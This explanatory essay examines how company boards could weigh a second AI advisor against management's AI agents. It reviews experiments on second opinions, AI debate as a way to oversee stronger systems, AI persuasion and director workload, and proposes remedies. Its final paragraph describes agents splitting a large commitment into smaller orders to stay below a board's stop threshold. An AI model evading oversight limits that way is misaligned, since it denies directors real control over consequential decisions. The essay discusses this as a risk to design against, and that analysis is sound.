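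When the advisor is right, as it was about the moved due dates, the director needs to see the record that proves it, such as the old and new dates on a few invoices. She also has to be willing to hold up a plan that management has already prepared. When management's system is right, she needs the same access to records and has to be willing to accept that the advisor was mistaken. Suppose the advisor warns that a large customer has stopped paying, and management's agents reply that the customer returned a faulty shipment and owes nothing for it. A credit note for the shipment would confirm the agents' account, and she should then stop worrying about that customer.

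If the directors accept every agreed answer and settle each disagreement correctly with probability s, the share of questions they get right is

85.5% + 9% × s.

If directors toss a coin whenever the two systems disagree, they settle half the disagreements correctly and are right 90% of the time overall, the same as with management's system alone. Always siding with the advisor also gives 90%. Settling four out of five disagreements correctly gives 92.7%, and settling all of them correctly gives 94.5%. The advisor therefore improves the board's answers only if directors can tell, better than chance, which system is right when the two differ.

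Even without that ability, the second system gives directors a list of 90 questions on which one of the systems must be wrong. On the other 910 they mostly get reassurance, which is partly justified because agreed answers are right 94.0% of the time. But a director who assumed that the two systems made independent mistakes would be too confident, putting the figure at 98.8%.

### Experiments on second opinions

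Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the second case more dangerous. People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Their own experiment tested how people respond to agreement between AI verdicts when it is unrelated to accuracy. The participants were 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but were not professional dealers. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. Everyone saw an AI model's overall verdict. Half also saw two separate verdicts from the same model, one based on photographs and the other on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall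 verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

When the readings agreed, showing them made people follow correct advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and correct wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). When the readings disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. The wrong advice in the agreement group came from only eight cars, so the size of the drop in corrections is uncertain. But any such drop would be a concern for a board whose advisor runs on the same model as management's agents.

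Showing more information still improved the overall results. People who saw both readings and written explanations judged 66.9% of prices correctly, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the verdict. Either group would have scored 75% by accepting every verdict. The extra material helped because people deferred more to a system that was better at the task than they were, not because it helped them find the system's mistakes. Directors might benefit in the same way from an advisor that reads ledgers better than they can, but deferring to it could hurt them when it is wrong about something important.

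Several AI advisors can be better than one when their errors differ. In Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 crowd workers each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AI systems, each right 70% of the time. Depending on their group, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. On income, people with three advisors were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. Three advisors also helped on dating but not significantly on reoffending, and five gave no further benefit.

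Unanimous panels strongly influenced people's answers. On the income task, people who began with the right answer kept it 60% of the time when one of the three systems agreed with them, but only 21% of the time when none did. The pattern was similar on the other two tasks. But a lone dissenting system also made people less likely to switch from a wrong answer to the majority's correct one. On the income task, they switched 46% of the time with a dissenting system and 90% without one.

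In the best-known earlier study, *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), crowd workers judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some also saw another crowd worker's judgement. Those who did accepted the AI's wrong answers less often, by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations depending on how often the second opinion agreed with the AI. But they also rejected more of its correct answers, by 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They took longer to decide, at least when the second opinion often disagreed with the AI.

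In a second experiment, researchers told some of the 516 participants that the second opinion came from another AI. It came from the same set of crowd workers' judgements, so the experiment tested the effect of the label, not of a second AI's mistakes. The label made no significant difference overall. One group was in a similar position to a board with two similar systems, because its second opinion was labelled as an AI's and usually agreed with the first. That group rejected more correct advice but did not reject significantly more wrong advice, and it was less accurate than people who saw no second opinion.

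In the third experiment, 336 participants could choose when to request a second opinion. The overall results were much the same as before. Participants who asked for a second opinion, and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones. This may be because people have some sense of when an AI is wrong, but people who choose to ask may also differ from those who don't.

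The studies conflict on whether agreement or disagreement affects people's trust. In Lu and colleagues' study, people trusted the AI less when another opinion disagreed with it, but did not trust it more when one agreed. The car buyers responded to agreement and ignored disagreement. Presentation may explain part of the difference. The car buyers saw an overall verdict that had already settled the conflict between the readings, while the film-review participants had to settle it themselves. A director with a board pack and a separate briefing is in a position closer to that of the film-review participants. Seeing agreement or disagreement did not make people much better at telling good advice from bad in either study.

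None of these participants were company directors. The closest evidence on senior managers is a 2025 experiment by José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders, in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. After making a first forecast, some talked to colleagues and others consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were worse than those of the group that talked to colleagues. The experiment covered one share over a limited period, and the executives had only one AI system to consult, so it does not show how consulting two would affect their judgment.

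Two AI accounts of a company may agree because both models make the same forecasting error. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models expected recent trends in share prices to continue, although the trends in individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges of likely outcomes were too narrow. Two models that share this error could both predict that a company's growth last year will continue, and the directors would have no disagreement to investigate.

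Directors also decide as a group, which most of these studies leave out. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) formed ten committees to rank three pupils' essays, each with two English teachers and an AI member with an equal vote. A hidden human operator controlled when the AI spoke, because the speech technology of the time could not follow a live discussion. The teachers valued its opinion and thought it made the result more objective, but they gave it a secondary role because it could not build on what others had said. This suggests that a group may resist an AI more than individuals do, though current systems follow a conversation far better.

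### Setting the two systems against each other

A board could also have the two systems argue with each other instead of giving their opinions side by side. Researchers call this debate, and Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Each system tries to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the judge has to understand only the points in dispute.

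At the distributor, management's agents might report that overdue invoices fell from 8% to 3%. The advisor replies that the usual payment terms rose from 30 to 60 days. The agents answer that strong customers asked for the longer terms, and the advisor proposes asking 20 customers whether they did. The directors could never have checked the whole ledger, but someone can phone 20 customers. Debate works best when it ends with a small question that a person can answer. It helps less if the decisive fact is in a log that only one side can read.

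Early results were encouraging under favourable conditions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), models debated questions about a text that they could read and the judges could not. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The comparison with a board is reasonable because a director also has not read the ledger that the two systems are arguing about.

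Later studies found limits. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that, when no text was hidden, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly. A 2026 study it cites found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave human judges other kinds of help in supervising a model, and neither improved accuracy overall. *Confirmation bias* also reports that its researchers knew of no published test in which such a method beat having people simply talk to a leading model that argues for whichever answer it prefers.

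That simpler method is close to an ordinary board-side advisor, so the result is a real objection to building an elaborate debate. But the model in those tests was already highly accurate on questions with two possible answers, and it would be much less reliable on a company whose records it could not fully see.

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with a total of 507 human judges. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. A single AI that argued for one statement did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But that AI had to defend the false statement in half of its sessions, which a board is unlikely to ask of its advisor.

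Debate improved the judges' accuracy substantially, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers. The researchers had led about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject, so reaching the right answer was harder for them than it would be for most people. Directors can also start with a mistaken belief, particularly about a project they approved themselves. Debate could help them reconsider it, but few boards would want to rely on a judge with that level of accuracy when deciding whether to close a plant.

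Combining several people's judgements worked better. In the group version, the result of a weighted vote of human judges rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. This is encouraging for boards, which already have several people who can judge, though these panels worked without a chief executive present.

Having a third AI judge the argument would save directors' time, but the results for AI judges were mixed. After a debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four kinds of supervision game. Debate did best, but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger relative to its supervisor. A company that keeps upgrading its agents would therefore need increasingly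 capable judges.

These experiments also differ from a board's work because the researchers know the correct answers, so they can score a judge's decisions and change the procedure if it fails. A board may wait years to learn whether a customer was creditworthy, and may never find out if it refused the credit. Directors therefore get little practice at recognising which system tends to be right about which subjects.

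Access to the facts will usually be unequal too. In the experiments with a hidden text, both debaters could quote from it. But management's agents can cite any record in the company, while the advisor can cite only records in the systems it is allowed to read, so the agents may win because they have more to quote. If the advisor was not allowed to check a claim, directors should treat it as unproven, even if the advisor had no reply to it.

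The third difference is that management keeps running the company during the argument. A judge in an experiment has to choose a side, but if directors cannot decide who is right about credit terms, the agents keep giving customers 60 days to pay, so indecision favors management. The agents can also change what the argument is about, for instance by collecting the disputed invoices before the board's next meeting.

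Two AI systems may also stop disagreeing as they talk. Anthropic's shop manager and its AI chief executive moved towards the same view over their conversations. Carro and colleagues expected something similar, so they required each debater to argue a consistent position. A board would need to give its advisor a comparable instruction. An advisor told to disagree will sometimes argue a bad case well, so the board should keep the debate separate from the briefing in which the advisor reports its own conclusion.

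### Persuasive accounts

Language models can write very convincing text for any side of an argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

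The debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In a later experiment, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give their own money to a charity.

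The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply quickly. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters, who by then had received about eight hours of coaching.

These participants were members of the public, mostly discussing contested policies, and each conversation involved only one persuader. Any claim about how a director would respond to two persuasive accounts is therefore an inference. If the accounts disagree, their effects might roughly cancel and leave her believing whatever she believed before. She would feel well informed because she had heard both sides, but she could not judge which account was true from how persuasive each one was.

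Directors might favour one account because of the order in which they hear the two. Carro and colleagues had their debaters argue simultaneously because earlier work suggested that judges can favour whoever speaks second. In a boardroom, management would often speak second, since directors read the advisor's briefing at home and executives present at the meeting. The chair could give directors both sides' written answers at the same time, or let the advisor reply after the presentation.

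If the two accounts agree, a director who had doubts faces pressure from both and is the most likely to give way. This is the worst result in the second of the four cases, because her doubts may be the only sign that both systems are wrong.

A word limit on both systems is a sensible precaution, since limiting length and speed removed the AI's advantage over trained people. The board might allow each system 100 words on a disputed point and require it to identify one record that a person could check. But a short answer can still be false, and too tight a limit would cut out facts that the directors need. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also notes research suggesting that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Directors should look at the cited record even when the answer confirms what they already think.

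### What fits into a director's year

Directors have little time to check records. According to surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body, a public-company director spent around 250 hours a year on one board in the late 2010s. If meetings, travel, committees and ordinary reading take 200 of those hours, each director has 50 left to examine disagreements between the two systems. A board of ten could have every director examine every disagreement, or assign each disagreement to two directors.

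| Disagreements a year | Time for each if every director examines all of them | Time for each if two directors examine it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75 minutes | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| 90 | 33 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 2,400 | 75 seconds | 6 minutes |

The middle row covers the 90 disagreements from the 1,000 questions, and the last row covers an advisor that sends 200 warnings a month, or 2,400 a year. If a proper examination takes two hours, a director working alone can do 25 a year. The board can handle 90 only by dividing them up, and then eight of the ten directors have to take the word of the two who examined each one. The board could not handle 2,400 even by dividing them up.

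These figures also include no time for the 910 questions on which the systems agree. Suppliers of board software promise to save directors time, and an advisor that summarises the pack probably does. Responding to one supplier's promise of "instant insights", Larcker and colleagues say they expect preparation to take longer. They say this has already happened at companies that give directors much more information, because everyone then expects more of the directors. They also warn of "analysis paralysis", since asking for another analysis will take almost no effort. Directors will still need time to read and judge it.

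### Remedies

The simplest remedy is for directors to write down their own view before they see either system's answer. The evidence for this is weaker than its popularity suggests. Everyone in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment recorded an answer first, and on the income task those who were right still switched to a unanimous panel's wrong answer about four times out of five. The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price had also made a first forecast. People apparently treat an early answer as provisional and revise it when a machine's confident answer contradicts it.

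The directors' first answers may be more useful if the board counts them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours combining judgements that people and AI systems reach separately over showing people the AI's advice and letting them adjust. A chair could collect the directors' first answers and put them beside the two systems' answers at the meeting. If seven of ten directors later changed their minds and none could name a record that persuaded them, the chair would know they were deferring. This works for questions directors already know something about, such as whether to buy a competitor, but their first answer on whether an invoice is overdue would be a guess.

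Asking AI for objections instead of a summary has better, though indirect, support. One dissenting AI greatly helped Tsuchiya and Baba's participants keep their correct answers. Boards have also started asking for objections. Besides the director who has AI argue against every deal, Birchall mentions a chief executive who has it play an activist investor, a shareholder who buys into a company to demand changes. The head of Diligent told him that this spares people an "awkward" argument because nobody has to play devil's advocate.

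An AI that must object to everything will also object to good proposals, and Lu and colleagues found that a disagreeing opinion made people reject correct advice along with wrong advice. A standing critic could therefore make the board more cautious without improving its decisions. Directors can reduce this problem by asking the AI for its strongest objection and the record that would settle it. The board could then track how often each type of objection proves right and ignore the types that never do.

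Having human analysts check random samples is the best remedy for the 55 questions that both systems get wrong, because analysts can find errors even where the systems agree. None of the experiments above tested this, so the case for it rests on a simple sampling calculation. Suppose an analyst picks 50 of the 910 agreed answers at random and works out each one from the original documents. If 55 of the 910 are wrong, she would find about three errors and have roughly a 96% chance of finding at least one. At three hours an answer, this takes 150 hours a year, or about a month of one person's work.

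Directors would learn from the sample how far to trust agreement between the systems, which they can't find out by comparing the two answers. The sample would leave about 52 of the wrong answers uncorrected, so she should also check every agreed answer on which a large decision depends, such as the guarantee. She should reach her own conclusion before she sees the systems' answers. If she starts with two matching reports, she is in the same position as the car buyers, and her signature may reassure directors without adding a real check.

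Mark Freebairn, who runs the board practice at the search firm Odgers, asked Birchall, "How can you test what an algorithm tells you is right?" Someone can check many facts about a company by reading a contract or calling a customer. But a forecast cannot yet be compared with the outcome, so an analyst can check only the figures and assumptions behind it.

The board can also decide in advance which disagreements will stop a decision. This remedy has no direct experimental support either, but it prevents management from carrying on while a serious disagreement is unresolved. The distributor's board might rule that its agents may not proceed if the two systems differ by more than £2 million on a decision that would be hard to reverse. The stop would last ten working days while a person examined the records and reported to the directors. If a tenth of the 90 disagreements met this test, the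 rule would delay nine decisions a year, including four or five that management had got right.

The company can tolerate those delays if the rule covers only large and irreversible decisions. Stopping for every disagreement would halt the company about seven times a month, and directors would soon start approving decisions without examining them. They will sometimes want to waive even a narrow rule, perhaps because a seller says an offer expires on Friday. A waiver should require a vote and a written reason, so that ignoring the advisor is no easier than listening to it.

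Management's agents could also learn to stay below the limit. An agent could split a £3 million commitment into three orders of £1 million, possibly just because large orders had taken longer in the past. The rule should therefore apply to the total value of related orders, and the analyst's sample should include some decisions just below the limit.
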